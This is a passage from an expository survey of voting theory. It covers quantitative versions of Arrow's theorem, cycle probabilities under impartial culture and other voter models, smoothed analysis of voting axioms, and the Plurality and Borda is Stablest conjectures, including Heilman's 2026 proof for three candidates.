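Kalai's formula also limits how often rules that are far from dictatorial can avoid a cycle. Some rules give all voters the same role, meaning that relabelling the voters can move any voter into any other's place without changing the rule. As the electorate grows, the chance of no cycle under such a rule cannot exceed about 91.92%.

If all voters have the same role, their single-vote terms have equal coefficients. Majority rule makes these coefficients as large as possible, and their squares then add up to about 2/π, or 0.637, in a large electorate. In the most favourable case, the remaining 0.363 all belongs to products of three votes. S(1/3) would then be 0.637/3 + 0.363/27, or about 0.226, which gives the 91.92% figure.

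For balanced rules in which every voter has little influence, Majority is Stablest lowers this limit to the 91.2% that majority rule achieves. Under these rules, S(1/3) can exceed majority's value only by an amount that goes to zero as the voters' influences do. The result still holds if the three pairs have different rules, as long as each is balanced. Mossel points out that majority asymptotically produces the fewest cycles of all balanced, low-influence rules, even though Condorcet's paradox seems to be an argument against deciding pairs by majority.

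This comparison covers only methods that decide each pair separately. The Borda count never produces a cycle, but it violates IIA.

With more than three candidates, majority rule is also asymptotically the most likely to produce a Condorcet winner among low-influence rules that treat candidates alike. That chance falls roughly in proportion to 1/m as the number of candidates m grows. The chance that majority comparisons produce a complete ranking falls much faster, like e^(−c·m^(5/3)) for some positive constant c. Mossel notes that very little is known about which rule is most likely to produce a complete ranking.

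At the other extreme, a rule that treats candidates alike has only products of an odd number of votes, so S(1/3) is positive and the chance of no cycle is always above 3/4. Tossing a coin for each pair would make the chance exactly 3/4, because six of the eight possible records are rankings. Keller (2009), in *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized Social Welfare Functions*, proved Kalai's conjecture that a lower bound of 3/4 also holds when the three pairs have different rules, provided each rule is balanced and monotone. A rule is monotone if extra support never hurts a candidate.

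Voters who prefer A to B also tend to prefer C to B. Under monotonicity, extra votes can only help a candidate, so the results f(x) and g(y) for these two pairs cannot be positively correlated. The same holds for the other two combinations. By the same expression as before, the chance of a cycle is 1/4 plus a quarter of the sum of the three average products. None of these averages is positive, so the chance is at most 1/4.

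The bound fails without monotonicity. Suppose a rule reverses one voter's choice on B against C and copies that voter's choices on the other two pairs. Two of the voter's six possible rankings then produce a cycle, so the chance of no cycle is only 2/3.

### Rules that almost never produce a cycle

An election designer might accept a rule that produces a cycle once in a million elections. Quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem show that if such a rule satisfies IIA and ballots are random, its results differ on only a small share of profiles from those of a rule that never produces a cycle.

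The formula gives such a theorem almost directly. If the chance of a cycle is δ, then S(1/3) falls short of 1/3 by 4δ/3. Every product of three or more votes contributes at least 1/3 − 1/27 = 8/27 of its squared coefficient to this shortfall, so the squared coefficients of these products add up to at most 4.5δ. If 1% of elections produce cycles, single votes account for at least 95.5% of the total of all squared coefficients.

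A theorem by Friedgut, Kalai and Naor completes the argument by showing that a balanced rule close to a weighted sum of individual votes must nearly copy or reverse one voter. If several voters had large weights, the sum would take many different values and could not stay close to the rule's two outputs, +1 and −1. Minzer (2021), in *18.218 Topics in Combinatorics Spring 2021*, presents this proof for a single rule f. Kalai's theorem also allows different rules for the three pairs, but requires each to be balanced.

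Without balance, a rule that nearly always ranks A first also seldom produces a cycle, so dictatorships are not the only exceptions. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) removed the balance requirement and extended the result to any number of candidates. *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Keller, 2012) greatly improved the bound. The table gives the results for three candidates, where ε is the rule's distance from the nearest exception and c and C are positive constants.

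| Theorem | Assumptions besides IIA and impartial culture | Exceptions | Minimum chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai, 2002 | Each pair is equally likely to go either way | Dictatorships, including reversed ones | cε |
| Mossel, 2009 | None | Those, and rules that always put one candidate first or last | exp(−C/ε²¹) |
| Keller, 2012 | None | The same as Mossel's | cε³ |

For m candidates, the last two bounds hold with ε/m² in place of ε. The exceptions are then rules that divide the candidates into classes and always rank the classes in the same order. Any class of three or more has a dictator or an inverse dictator, as in Wilson's theorem, and a class of two can use any rule.

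Mossel's proof separates three cases. In the first, two different voters each have influence greater than η, on two different pairs. An inequality due to Borell shows that the other ballots leave both voters decisive at once with probability at least η³, even though the votes on the two pairs are negatively correlated. When that happens, the short proof of Arrow's theorem shows that at least one of the 36 combinations of the two voters' rankings produces a cycle, so the probability of a cycle is at least η³/36.

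In the second case, no voter has much influence on more than one pair. Replacing the votes with normal random variables, as in the proof of Majority is Stablest, shows that cycles occur unless one candidate nearly always comes first or last. In the remaining case, one voter has a lot of influence and everyone else has very little. Mossel fixes that voter's ballot to each of the six possible rankings in turn and applies the second case to the other voters.

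None of these bounds depends on the number of voters, so a larger electorate cannot make cycles disappear. But Mossel's bound is tiny. If C were 1 and ε were 10%, it would be exp(−10²¹). For any real electorate, that is far smaller than the 6⁻ⁿ that Arrow's original theorem already guarantees.

Keller's cubic bound is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. The following rule shows why. It always ranks B above A. It ranks C above B only if the vote for C over B reaches a threshold that random ballots reach with probability ε, and A above C only if the vote for A over C reaches a similar threshold. The rule is within ε of one that always puts B first. A cycle requires both rare results together. The probability of this is close to ε³, because voters who prefer A to C tend not to prefer C to B. It would be ε² if the two results were independent.

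A related example shows why Kalai's linear bound needs balance. Majority rule decides between B and C, while A almost always loses to both, with an upset of probability ε in each contest. A cycle has probability about ε^(9/8), which is much smaller than ε when ε is very small. Keller proved that 9/8 is also the right power if one measures how close the decision on any single pair comes to being fixed or dictatorial. The constant in his main theorem is still extremely small because he relies on Mossel's bound for rules far from every exception.

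These theorems assume IIA and let transitivity fail. The computer scientist Noam Nisan proposed the reverse, requiring the rule to always give a ranking but letting it sometimes violate IIA. To measure the violations, one draws a random profile, redraws it while keeping every voter's preference between two chosen candidates, and checks whether the group's order of those two changes. Nisan's argument, which Mossel completes, shows that for a rule far from the exceptions, the probability of such a change does not shrink to zero as the number of voters grows.

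Under the Borda count with three candidates, the difference between two candidates' totals has a correlation of 8/9 across the two profiles. In a large electorate, their order therefore changes with probability arccos(8/9)/π, or about 15%.

### Voters who influence each other

All of this assumes impartial culture, and cycles are much rarer in real political elections than that assumption predicts. In *Fourier Analysis for Social Choice*, Feys (2015) says the assumption's most troublesome feature is that it leaves out any correlation between voters, and warns against reading too much into results that depend on it.

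Uniform ballots are the easier assumption to relax. Keller's 2009 paper covers independent voters for whom each ranking is as likely as its reverse. If two thirds of the voters rank B in the middle, split evenly between A, B, C and C, B, A, and the other four rankings are equally common, majority cycles still occur about 7.2% of the time in a large electorate. Cycles stay common because every pair is still evenly matched.

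Mossel's theorem also holds when voters draw their ballots independently from any common distribution that gives every ranking a positive chance. But if that distribution clearly favours A over B, B over C and A over C, majority rule in a large electorate almost always ranks them A, B, C. Majority rule is then close to a rule that always returns the same ranking, which is one of the theorem's exceptions, so the theorem is compatible with majority cycles almost never occurring.

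Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, studied voters who influence one another. In their main model, each voter's own ranking is still uniformly random, but profiles become less likely the more pairwise disagreements they contain. A parameter β measures the strength of this effect, and β = 0 is impartial culture. For three candidates and β below 3/4, the chance that majority rule produces no cycle approaches

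(3/(2π)) arccos(3/(4β − 9)).

The chance that there is no majority cycle is 91.2% at β = 0 and about 96.1% at β = 1/2, and it approaches 100% as β approaches 3/4. Below 3/4, a quantitative Arrow theorem still holds for every rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Above 3/4, the chance of a majority cycle shrinks exponentially with the number of voters.

The kind of influence matters as well as its strength. In Koehler and Mossel's second model, voters are in pairs and each influences only their partner. The probability of a cycle remains positive at any fixed strength of influence, because many independent pairs behave much like many independent voters. Cycles vanish only if influence creates a shared opinion across the electorate.

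### Smoothed analysis

Another way to avoid impartial culture is to assume almost nothing about voters' opinions and add only a little randomness. Computer scientists use this approach, called smoothed analysis, to study algorithms that are slow on a few contrived inputs but fast in practice. An adversary chooses the worst input, and random noise then disturbs it. If the problem disappears when noise is added, it is unlikely to matter.

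Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, applied smoothed analysis to voting. An adversary chooses a distribution of rankings for each voter from a given set, making voters' underlying opinions as similar or as opposed as that set allows. The voters then draw their ballots independently. Xia proved that, in the worst case, the chance of a majority cycle either vanishes exponentially as the electorate grows or does not vanish at all.

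Which of these happens depends on the mixtures of opinions the adversary can choose. If every available mixture produces clear majorities without a cycle, random variation quickly becomes too small to create one as the electorate grows. But if the adversary can choose Condorcet's three equal groups, and noise replaces 10% of the ballots with random ones, each majority in the cycle falls only from 66.7% to 65%, so the cycle is practically certain to survive in a large electorate.

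Ties are more fragile than cycles. A rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike cannot always choose a single winner, but Xia showed that noise makes this conflict disappear as the number of voters, n, grows. The rate depends on how ties are broken. With four candidates and many common rules, breaking ties by the ranking that appears on the most ballots reduces the chance of a conflict from the order of n^(−1/2) to n^(−6).

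In *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) looked for a general pattern, using a model in which the adversary fixes an entire profile and noise then disturbs each ballot independently. They found that the outcome depends on where a rule's failures lie among all possible profiles.

| Noise makes failures rare | Failures can persist despite noise |
|---|---|
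| Naming a single winner | Electing the Condorcet winner |
| Resisting manipulation by small groups | IIA |
| Participation: voters never lose by turning out | Electing a candidate whom a majority ranks first |
| Extra support never hurts a candidate | Agreement when groups with the same winner combine |

The failures on the left occur close to ties, because a few voters can change the result only if the leading candidates are nearly level. Noise makes an exact or near tie unlikely in a large electorate. The failures on the right fill whole regions, so the adversary can start well inside one. In the earlier profile where 60% of voters rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A, the Borda count elects B although A is the Condorcet winner, and both facts remain true after small changes to the ballots.

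This distinction favors Condorcet methods. With four or more candidates, no rule can always elect the Condorcet winner and also satisfy participation, a known result restated in *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (2021). Condorcet methods always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, and noise in the votes makes participation failures rare under the standard rules. Noise does not similarly reduce how often positional scoring rules fail to elect the Condorcet winner.

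The favourable results may require enormous electorates. Earlier bounds depend on the chance that noise turns a ballot into any other ranking, including its exact reverse, and realistic noise seldom reverses a ballot. Flanigan and colleagues therefore also studied the Mallows model, in which the chance of a new ranking is proportional to φᵈ. Here d is the number of pairs whose order has changed, and φ is between 0 and 1. With ten candidates, a complete reversal changes all 45 pairs, so at φ = 0.1 it is 10⁴⁵ times less likely than an unchanged ballot.

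Under this model, the number of voters needed for plurality and the Borda count grows only polynomially with the number of candidates and with 1/φ. For minimax and the rule that elects the candidate with the fewest last places, it may grow exponentially with the number of candidates. Small changes to a ballot often don't change the result under these two rules, so noise is slow to break ties.

Noise also appears to resolve Arrow's theorem, but Flanigan and colleagues call the reason trivial. A voter is not a dictator if the rule overrules even one of their preferences in one profile. A rule could therefore copy one voter everywhere except in a few profiles that noise almost never produces, and still satisfy non-dictatorship as Arrow defined it. The quantitative theorems rule out this solution for random ballots, because such a rule is close to a dictatorship by their measure. Flanigan and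 colleagues leave open whether noise can also resolve a slightly stronger version of Arrow's theorem that excludes the trivial solution.

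## Noise stability when voters name one of several candidates

Majority is Stablest compares rules for two candidates. When there are three or more and each ballot names one, the natural counterpart of majority rule is plurality. Around 2004, Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell asked whether, among rules that give every voter little influence, plurality is also the one under which random errors are least likely to change the winner. For three candidates, mathematicians have proved that it is when errors are very common, but they have not proved it for rare errors.

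### The conjecture

Suppose each of n voters independently names one of k candidates, all equally likely. As before, each ballot is corrupted with probability ε, meaning that a random ballot replaces it, and ρ = 1 − ε. With three candidates, a random replacement names the original candidate a third of the time, so corrupting 1% of the ballots changes about 0.67% of them. Stability is now the probability that the winner stays the same.

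Isaksson and Mossel (2009), in *Maximally Stable Gaussian Partitions with Discrete Applications*, gave the Plurality is Stablest conjecture its precise form. They count a candidate's result as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A voter's influence on that candidate is the variance of the result when only that voter's ballot changes at random, averaged over everyone else's ballots. The conjecture is that for every k, ρ and δ > 0, there is a threshold τ > 0 such that any rule under which no voter's influence on any candidate exceeds τ satisfies:

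- If ρ ≥ 0 and the rule is balanced, the chance of the same winner is at most plurality's chance in a large electorate, plus δ.
- If ρ < 0, the chance of the same winner is at least plurality's chance in a large electorate, minus δ.

As with two candidates, balance excludes rules that ignore the ballots, and the limit on influence excludes dictatorships. With three candidates, a dictatorship's winner changes with probability only 2ε/3.

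A negative ρ means that a ballot is less likely to name the same candidate than if it were replaced at random. The lowest possible value is −1/(k − 1), which is −1/2 with three candidates. At that value, every voter switches to one of the other two candidates. For negative ρ, plurality should be the rule most likely to change its winner. The comparison need not be limited to balanced rules, because a rule that always elects A never changes its winner.

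### Plurality as a division of the plane

We can picture plurality with three candidates by drawing an arrow of length 1 for each candidate from a common centre, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. Each ballot is a step along its candidate's arrow, and the total is the sum of the steps. A vote for A moves the total one unit forward in A's direction, and a vote for B or C moves it half a unit back. If A has N of the n votes, the total lies (3N − n)/2 units along A's direction. This grows with N, so the candidate with the most votes is the one whose arrow is closest in direction to the total. Plurality therefore divides the plane into three 120-degree sectors centred on the arrows and elects the candidate whose sector contains the total.

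In a large electorate, after rescaling, the total behaves like a random point with two independent standard normal coordinates. The corrupted ballots give a second point, whose coordinates have correlation ρ with those of the first. The winner stays the same when both points fall in the same sector, which has probability

1/3 + 3([arccos(−ρ)]² − [arccos(ρ/2)]²)/(4π²).

At ρ = 0 this is 1/3, the chance that two unrelated elections have the same winner, and at ρ = 1 it is 1. The winner changes about 6.7% of the time when errors replace 1% of the ballots and 20.9% of the time when they replace 10%.

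| Rule for three candidates | Winner changes, ε = 1% | Winner changes, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Always elect A | 0% | 0% |
| Dictator | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Plurality | 6.7% | 20.9% |
| Two-tier plurality | 21.0% | 36.8% |
| Lottery that ignores the ballots | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Two-tier plurality works like two-tier majority, but with a plurality vote at each level, so the formula applies twice. Corrupting 1% of the ballots changes 6.7% of the delegates, which has about the same effect as corrupting 10% of the delegates' own votes.

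When errors are rare, they change the winner 1.5 times as often under plurality with three candidates as under majority rule with two. Small errors can change the winner only if the vote total lies close to a border between regions where different candidates win. With two candidates, this border is a full line through the centre, or two half-lines, and with three candidates it consists of three half-lines.

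Other rules have longer borders. For example, suppose A wins if A leads C by at least a set number of votes, C wins if C leads A by at least that number, and B wins otherwise. This rule divides the plane into three parallel strips. If the number is chosen so that each candidate is equally likely to win, the rule is balanced and every voter has little influence, but its winner changes about 8.2% of the time at 1% corruption.

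### The Standard Simplex conjecture

The same question can be asked about two random points in a space of any number of dimensions, without any ballots. Each point has independent standard normal coordinates, and matching coordinates of the two points have correlation ρ. Suppose k regions divide the space, each equally likely to contain a random point. For positive ρ, the Standard Simplex conjecture describes the division that makes the two points most likely to fall in the same region. This division assigns every point to the nearest corner of a regular simplex centered at the origin, which is an equilateral triangle for three regions and a regular tetrahedron for four. If the space has more than k − 1 dimensions, the division ignores the extra ones. For negative ρ, the conjecture says that the same division makes the two points least likely to share a region, even compared with divisions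 into unequal regions.

Isaksson and Mossel proved that this conjecture implies Plurality is Stablest. The invariance principle turns a rule with small influences into a division of space with nearly the same stability, though some points may be shared between candidates. To remove this sharing, one can cut the space into tiny cubes and give each candidate a piece of every cube proportional to their share of it. The noise moves points much further than the width of a cube, so this barely affects the stability. If no division is more stable than the simplex, no rule with small influences can be noticeably more stable than plurality.

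The converse also holds, because any division of space into three regions gives a voting rule. The rule splits the electorate into many large groups, computes each group's total in the plane as above, and combines the coordinates of all the totals into one point in a higher-dimensional space. It elects the candidate whose region contains that point. Because the groups are large, each voter has little influence. A division more stable than the three sectors would therefore produce a rule more stable than plurality. The equivalence holds for ρ from −1/(k − 1) to 1. Below that range the geometric question still makes sense, but no pattern of changed ballots corresponds to it.

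The study of soap bubbles supports the conjecture. The double bubble theorem shows that the smallest surface that encloses and separates two given volumes consists of parts of spheres that meet at 120 degrees. Similarly, the shortest border that divides the plane into three equally likely regions, with length weighted by the normal density, consists of three half-lines that meet at 120 degrees. As ρ approaches 1, only points near the border change region, so the division with the shortest border should be the most stable.

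### Unequal chances

When one of two candidates is more likely to win, the most stable rule requires fewer votes for that candidate. In 2016, Heilman, Mossel and Neeman proved that the analogous rule for three candidates, plurality with some bonus votes for the stronger candidates, is not the most stable.

In the plane, bonus votes slide the three sectors away from the centre. The result cannot be the best division, because it fails a condition that every best division meets. At every point on the border between the regions of A and B, the chance that the point's noisy copy lands in A's region, minus the chance that it lands in B's, must be the same. If this difference varied along the border, one could make the division more stable by giving B a sliver of A's region at one place and giving A an equally probable sliver of B's region at another.

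The centred sectors pass this test because each border is a line of mirror symmetry, which makes the difference zero everywhere. After a slide, at least two borders no longer line up with the centre. On average, noise pulls points towards the centre, so the copy of a point on such a border is more likely to land on one side than the other. Far from where the three borders meet, this bias is constant. Closer in, some copies land in C's region, which changes the difference, so the test fails.

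The counterexample made the original conjecture harder to prove. The known proofs of Majority is Stablest work whatever chances the two candidates have, but a proof for three candidates must rely on their chances being equal, because the statement is false otherwise. Heilman (2023) adds in *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at Most 1/10* that the best regions may have no simple description when the chances are unequal.

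It also limits how well the conjecture could apply to real elections, where candidates rarely start with equal chances. For three candidates with unequal chances, nobody knows which rule is the most stable.

### From tiny correlations to 1/10

A voting rule for a large electorate can correspond to a division of a space with very many dimensions, so a proof that works only in the plane is not enough on its own. Heilman and Tarter (2021) showed in *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Small Correlations* that the most stable division into k regions never needs more than k − 1 dimensions, so for three candidates a proof in the plane is enough.

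Their idea is to slide the whole division a tiny distance in some direction. A slide can change the probabilities of the regions, but these add up to 1, so only k − 1 of them can vary independently. In n dimensions, at least n − k + 1 independent directions therefore leave all the probabilities unchanged to a first approximation. Heilman and Tarter calculate that a slide in any of these directions would make the division more stable, unless the division looks the same after the slide. The best division cannot become more stable, so it must look the same after a slide in any of these directions. It therefore depends on only k − 1 coordinates, which for three candidates means a division of the plane.

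Heilman had already proved the conjecture in the plane for very small positive correlations. Together the two results gave the first proof of Plurality is Stablest at any fixed level of noise, but only for correlations below a threshold no larger than 10 to the power of −10¹⁰. At such a correlation, errors replace practically every ballot.

Heilman extended the range in 2023 to all correlations between −1/43 and 1/10. He describes each point by its distance from the centre and its angle, and separates the stability of a division into two parts. The first depends only on what share of each circle around the centre belongs to each region. The second depends on how the regions are arranged around the circles, and is greatest when each region has a 120-degree arc of every circle. The first part, however, is greatest when each circle belongs entirely to one region, so that the regions form rings.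 Heilman showed that, for small correlations, a division gains less in the first part than it loses in the second.

Negative correlations posed a further problem, because the aim is then to make two points unlikely to share a region. On large circles, two half-circles do this better than three equal arcs, so one cannot prove the conjecture circle by circle, though it can still hold for the plane as a whole.

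### The 2026 proof

*Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (Heilman, 2026) proved the three-candidate conjecture for all correlations from −1/2 (the lowest possible value) to 2/5. For positive correlations, the proof has four steps.

1. By the theorem of Heilman and Tarter, it is enough to consider three equally likely regions of the plane.
2. On each circle around the centre, gather each region's share into a single arc, with the arcs for one region lined up from circle to circle. A known inequality shows that this cannot lower the stability. The arcs of different regions may overlap, but that does no harm because the aim is only an upper limit on the stability.
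3. Only the lengths of the arcs now matter. For each region and circle, record how far its share is above or below one third. Heilman proves that the division's advantage over the three sectors is at most a gain minus a cost. The gain comes from regions that have more than a third of several circles at once, since a point on one circle and its copy on another are then more likely to share a region. The cost comes from having arcs of unequal length.
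4. Show that the gain never exceeds the cost. Because each region has total probability 1/3, its surpluses on some circles must balance its deficits on others, and this limits the gain.

The 2023 proof estimated several pieces separately, and its estimates were too imprecise at larger correlations. The new proof makes one estimate for each pair of circles and adds them up over all pairs before comparing the gain with the loss. The fourth step comes down to showing that the square root of a double integral over the sizes of the two circles is below 2 for every correlation in the range.

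A computer program does this part using interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with an upper and a lower limit and rounds outwards, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the result. For correlations from 0.1 to 0.4, it divides the range into 90 slices and each circle-size variable into 1,600 steps, while a separate calculation by hand covers very large circles. The 2023 theorem covers the smaller correlations. The program's upper limit is 1.99983, but the true value may be well below that, because the program stops refining a slice as soon as its limit falls below 2. For negative correlations, a similar program gives an upper limit of 1.967. The language model ChatGPT 5.6 helped to produce these numerical checks.

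No other division is as good as the three sectors, except their rotations about the centre. Rotating them by a half-turn gives the rule that elects the candidate with the *fewest* votes, and in a large electorate this rule is exactly as stable as plurality. As with majority rule, stability alone cannot exclude the reversed version.

Computer scientists wanted the result at ρ = −1/2 because it determines how well a fast algorithm can approximate MAX-3-CUT, the version of Max-Cut that divides a network into three groups instead of two. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves about 83.6% of the maximum, and Heilman shows that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. An internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture in a September 2026 paper listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), so the limit no longer depends on an unproved assumption about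 unique games.

### What the range means for elections

A positive correlation of at most 2/5 means that errors replace at least 60% of the ballots. At 60%, the plurality winner changes about 51% of the time, compared with 67% if errors replaced every ballot. No working election has this many errors, and the conjecture remains unproved for realistic error rates, such as 1%.

Heilman thinks that small extensions beyond 2/5 are possible, but that a single argument is unlikely to cover all correlations. When the correlation ρ is near 0, the problem is mostly about averages over the whole plane, which Fourier analysis handles well, but when ρ is near 1, it is mostly about the length of borders. Work on borders that Heilman completed in 2019 already settles the limit as ρ approaches 1, but it does not show that the sectors are best at 1% corruption or any other fixed rate. The best division could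 in principle differ slightly from the sectors at every rate and approach them only in the limit.

Borell's inequality, which completed the proof of Majority is Stablest, nevertheless leaves little room for a better rule. It covers single regions of any probability, so we can apply it to each candidate's region in turn. A region with probability 1/3 is at most as stable as a half-plane with probability 1/3. Adding up the three regions gives a minimum for how often the winner must change under any balanced rule with very small influences:

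| Ballots replaced | Minimum from Borell's inequality | Plurality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 19.6% | 20.9% |

No rule can reach this minimum exactly, because three half-planes cannot fit together to fill the plane. Any rule of this kind that is more stable than plurality at 1% corruption therefore improves on it by at most about half a percentage point. The unproved part of the conjecture matters much less for choosing a voting method than for mathematics.

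The other assumptions matter more. As with two candidates, the figures describe nearly tied elections. The theorem also compares only rules for ballots that name one candidate, so it cannot show that plurality is more stable than the Borda count or a Condorcet method, which use full rankings.

### Four or more candidates

In August 2026, Heilman described the conjecture for four or more candidates as largely open. The reduction to few dimensions still works, so for four candidates one can study divisions of three-dimensional space. The circles then become spheres, and the conjectured best division cuts each sphere into four equal triangles with curved sides.

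The step that gathers each region's share into one piece works on a circle but not on a sphere. On a circle, the most compact piece is an arc, which is also the shape the conjecture requires. On a sphere, the most compact piece is a round cap, but four caps cannot cover a sphere without overlapping. Heilman knows of no general method for rearranging four regions into the triangles the conjecture requires.

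A second obstacle is that the best division of a single sphere may leave one of the four regions empty. In the 2023 paper, Heilman explains that without the requirement of equal probabilities, three equal wedges and an empty fourth region are more stable than four triangles when the correlation is small. For three regions on a circle, he could drop that requirement and still find that three equal arcs were best. A proof for four candidates would probably have to use the requirement from the start.

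Some evidence supports the conjecture for larger numbers of candidates. According to Isaksson and Mossel, calculations by Khot and colleagues imply that at the lowest possible correlation, −1/(k − 1), the conjecture becomes approximately true as k grows. At that correlation every voter switches to another candidate, so the calculations don't cover ordinary errors in an election with four candidates.

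## Noise stability when voters rank the candidates

Plurality is Stablest concerns ballots that name a single candidate. In 2021, Heilman asked whether a sensible version exists for ranked ballots. The obvious version adds nothing, because a rule for ranked ballots can ignore everything below first place. If no division of space is more stable than the one plurality produces, no balanced rule with small influences can be more stable than plurality by using the rest of the ranking.

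In 2022, Heilman therefore required that the rule never elect a Condorcet loser, a condition that plurality violates. He conjectured that the Borda count is the most stable rule that meets this condition.

### The conjecture

Ballots are random rankings of k candidates, as under impartial culture. With probability ε, corruption replaces a voter's whole ranking with a new random one. With three candidates, the new ranking matches the original one time in six, so corrupting 1% of the ballots changes about 0.83% of them.

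Under the Borda is Stablest conjecture, no balanced, low-influence rule that never elects a Condorcet loser is noticeably more stable than Borda in a large electorate. The conjecture has the same form as Plurality is Stablest for ρ from 0 to 1.

Heilman needed a condition that still restricts the voting rule when the electorate is large. Some conditions hardly do, because they apply only to profiles that random ballots almost never produce. However, about 91.2% of large random elections with three candidates have a Condorcet loser, the same share that have a Condorcet winner, because reversing every ballot turns one into the other. Plurality elects the Condorcet loser in a share of elections that does not shrink to zero as the electorate grows.

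The condition also excludes the reversed rule, which elects the candidate with the fewest Borda points, because that candidate is often a Condorcet loser. Stability alone cannot exclude this rule.

### Why all scoring rules are equally stable

Heilman's argument uses the same picture as for plurality, with three arrows of length 1 placed 120 degrees apart. Under the Borda count, a ballot that ranks A, B, C moves the total 2 units along A's arrow and 1 unit along B's. If A gets S of the T points awarded, the total lies (3S − T)/2 units along A's direction. T is fixed, so the candidate with the most points is again the one whose arrow is closest in direction to the total.

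Plurality has three possible steps, each of length 1, while Borda has six, each of length √3 and 60 degrees apart. In both cases random ballots favour no direction, so the total in a large electorate behaves like a normal random point with the same spread in every direction. Each ballot stays the same with probability 1 − ε and is otherwise redrawn independently, so the totals before and after corruption have correlation 1 − ε. After rescaling, both rules have the same distribution of totals, the same correlation and the same three sectors, so Borda has the same limiting stability as plurality at every error rate.

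Heilman does the calculation for any number of candidates, using the corners of a regular simplex in place of the arrows. Before rescaling, each Borda ballot contributes a variance of k²(k + 1)/(12(k − 1)) to each coordinate. The points given for each place affect only this variance, which rescaling removes, so the calculation works for every positional scoring rule that does not give all places the same points. For example, with three candidates and 1 point for first place, s for second and 0 for third, each step has length √(1 − s + s²), and the limit is the same for every s from 0 to 1.

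Stability alone therefore does not single out one scoring rule, but adding the condition that a Condorcet loser never wins singles out the Borda count. A Condorcet loser gets fewer than half the votes in every head-to-head contest. A candidate's Borda total is the sum of their votes in these contests, so a Condorcet loser has a below-average total and cannot win.

Every other scoring rule can elect a Condorcet loser. Take three candidates, and suppose s is below 1/2. Let a share p of the voters rank A first and the rest rank A last, with B and C sharing the other places evenly. A wins if p is above (1 + s)/3 and is a Condorcet loser if p is below 1/2, and some values of p satisfy both conditions. If s is above 1/2, let nearly all voters rank A second, half of them with B first and half with C first, and let the rest rank A last. A then wins on points but narrowly loses to both B and C head-to-head.

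*Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) credits the general result to Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976). It adds that Borda is the only scoring rule that dominates even one other at avoiding Condorcet losers. A rule whose points lie between plurality's and Borda's is therefore not uniformly safer than plurality.

### What is proved for three candidates

Heilman proved that if the Plurality is Stablest conjecture holds at some error rate, the Borda is Stablest conjecture holds at the same rate. In that case, plurality's limiting noise stability is an upper bound for all balanced, low-influence rules, including those for ranked ballots. Borda attains this bound and never elects a Condorcet loser.

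In 2023, Heilman used this implication to conclude that Borda is stablest with three candidates for correlations up to about 1/10. The 2026 theorem on plurality raises the upper limit to 2/5. From that theorem and the 2022 implication, one can infer that when errors replace at least 60% of the ballots, no balanced, low-influence rule that never elects a Condorcet loser is noticeably more stable than Borda. As with plurality, the conjecture is still open at realistic error rates.

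Heilman also proved a weaker result for all error rates and any number k of candidates. The most stable rule under the Condorcet loser condition depends on at most k! + k − 1 weighted totals of the ballots. For three candidates this limit is eight, while Borda uses only two totals, the coordinates of the point in the plane.

By the theorem, no permitted rule beats Borda, but other rules can match it. One such rule elects any candidate with more than half the first places and otherwise elects the Borda winner. It never elects a Condorcet loser. With three candidates and random ballots, each candidate gets about a third of the first places, so in a large electorate almost no one ever wins a majority of them, and the rule's limiting stability is the same as Borda's. Yet in the earlier profile with 60 voters for A, B, C and 40 for B, C, A, this rule elects A, while Borda elects B. The theorem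 gives no reason to prefer either result, because such lopsided profiles are so rare among random ballots that they have little effect on stability.

### Heilman's simulations

Heilman's computer simulations suggested that instant-runoff voting is not the most stable ranked rule that never elects a Condorcet loser, though he had thought it reasonable to expect that it would be. The table gives the estimated probability that corrupted votes change the winner.

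| Rule | 3 candidates, ε = 1% | 3 candidates, ε = 10% | 4 candidates, ε = 1% | 4 candidates, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | .066 | .209 | .078 | .251 |
| Borda | .066 | .214 | .084 | .255 |
| Kemeny | .071 | .215 | .091 | .273 |
| Instant-runoff | .078 | .225 | .103 | .295 |
| Ranked pairs | .096 | .243 | – | – |
| Copeland | .117 | .243 | .159 | .312 |

Plurality and Borda have the same limit for any number of candidates, so the gaps between their simulated figures must come from sampling error or the finite electorate. With four candidates and 1% corruption, the limit is about .081, which lies between the two simulated figures.

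Heilman attributes the order to complicated rules depending on more inequalities, which gives errors more chances to change the result. Border lengths make this more precise. With three candidates, the borders for Borda and plurality are equally long, 1.5 times the length of the border for majority rule with two candidates.

An election's three head-to-head margins form a point in three-dimensional space. Under Kemeny's rule, if there is no cycle, the winner switches between A and B when their margin passes through zero while both beat C. The borders where the winner switches in this way, one for each pair of candidates, add up to one full plane. In a cycle, the winner switches when the two smallest margins are equal, which adds another 0.59 of a plane. Kemeny's rule should therefore change its winner about 1.59 times as often as two-candidate majority, or about 7.1% of the time at 1% corruption.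 The simulation results match this prediction.

The figure for ranked pairs is harder to explain. With three candidates, Kemeny and ranked pairs both choose from the Minimax winners, so they always elect the same candidate unless there are ties. The gap between .071 and .096 must therefore come from ties or from how the simulation implemented the rules. *Stable Voting* (2021) leaves ranked pairs out of a comparison because, when margins are tied, a version that treats all voters and candidates alike without a lottery is hard to compute. The calculation for Kemeny also applies to ranked pairs, so the simulation probably makes ranked pairs look less stable than it is in a large electorate.

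Tie-breaking can also explain Copeland's result. With three candidates, Copeland's rule ties all of them whenever there is a cycle, which happens in about 8.8% of large random elections. If separate lotteries break the tie before and after corruption, they pick different winners two times in three, even if no ballot changes. Including this effect gives an estimate of about 12% at 1% corruption, close to the simulated 11.7%. A fixed method for resolving cycles, such as Kemeny's, removes this instability.

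### Requiring a Condorcet winner to win

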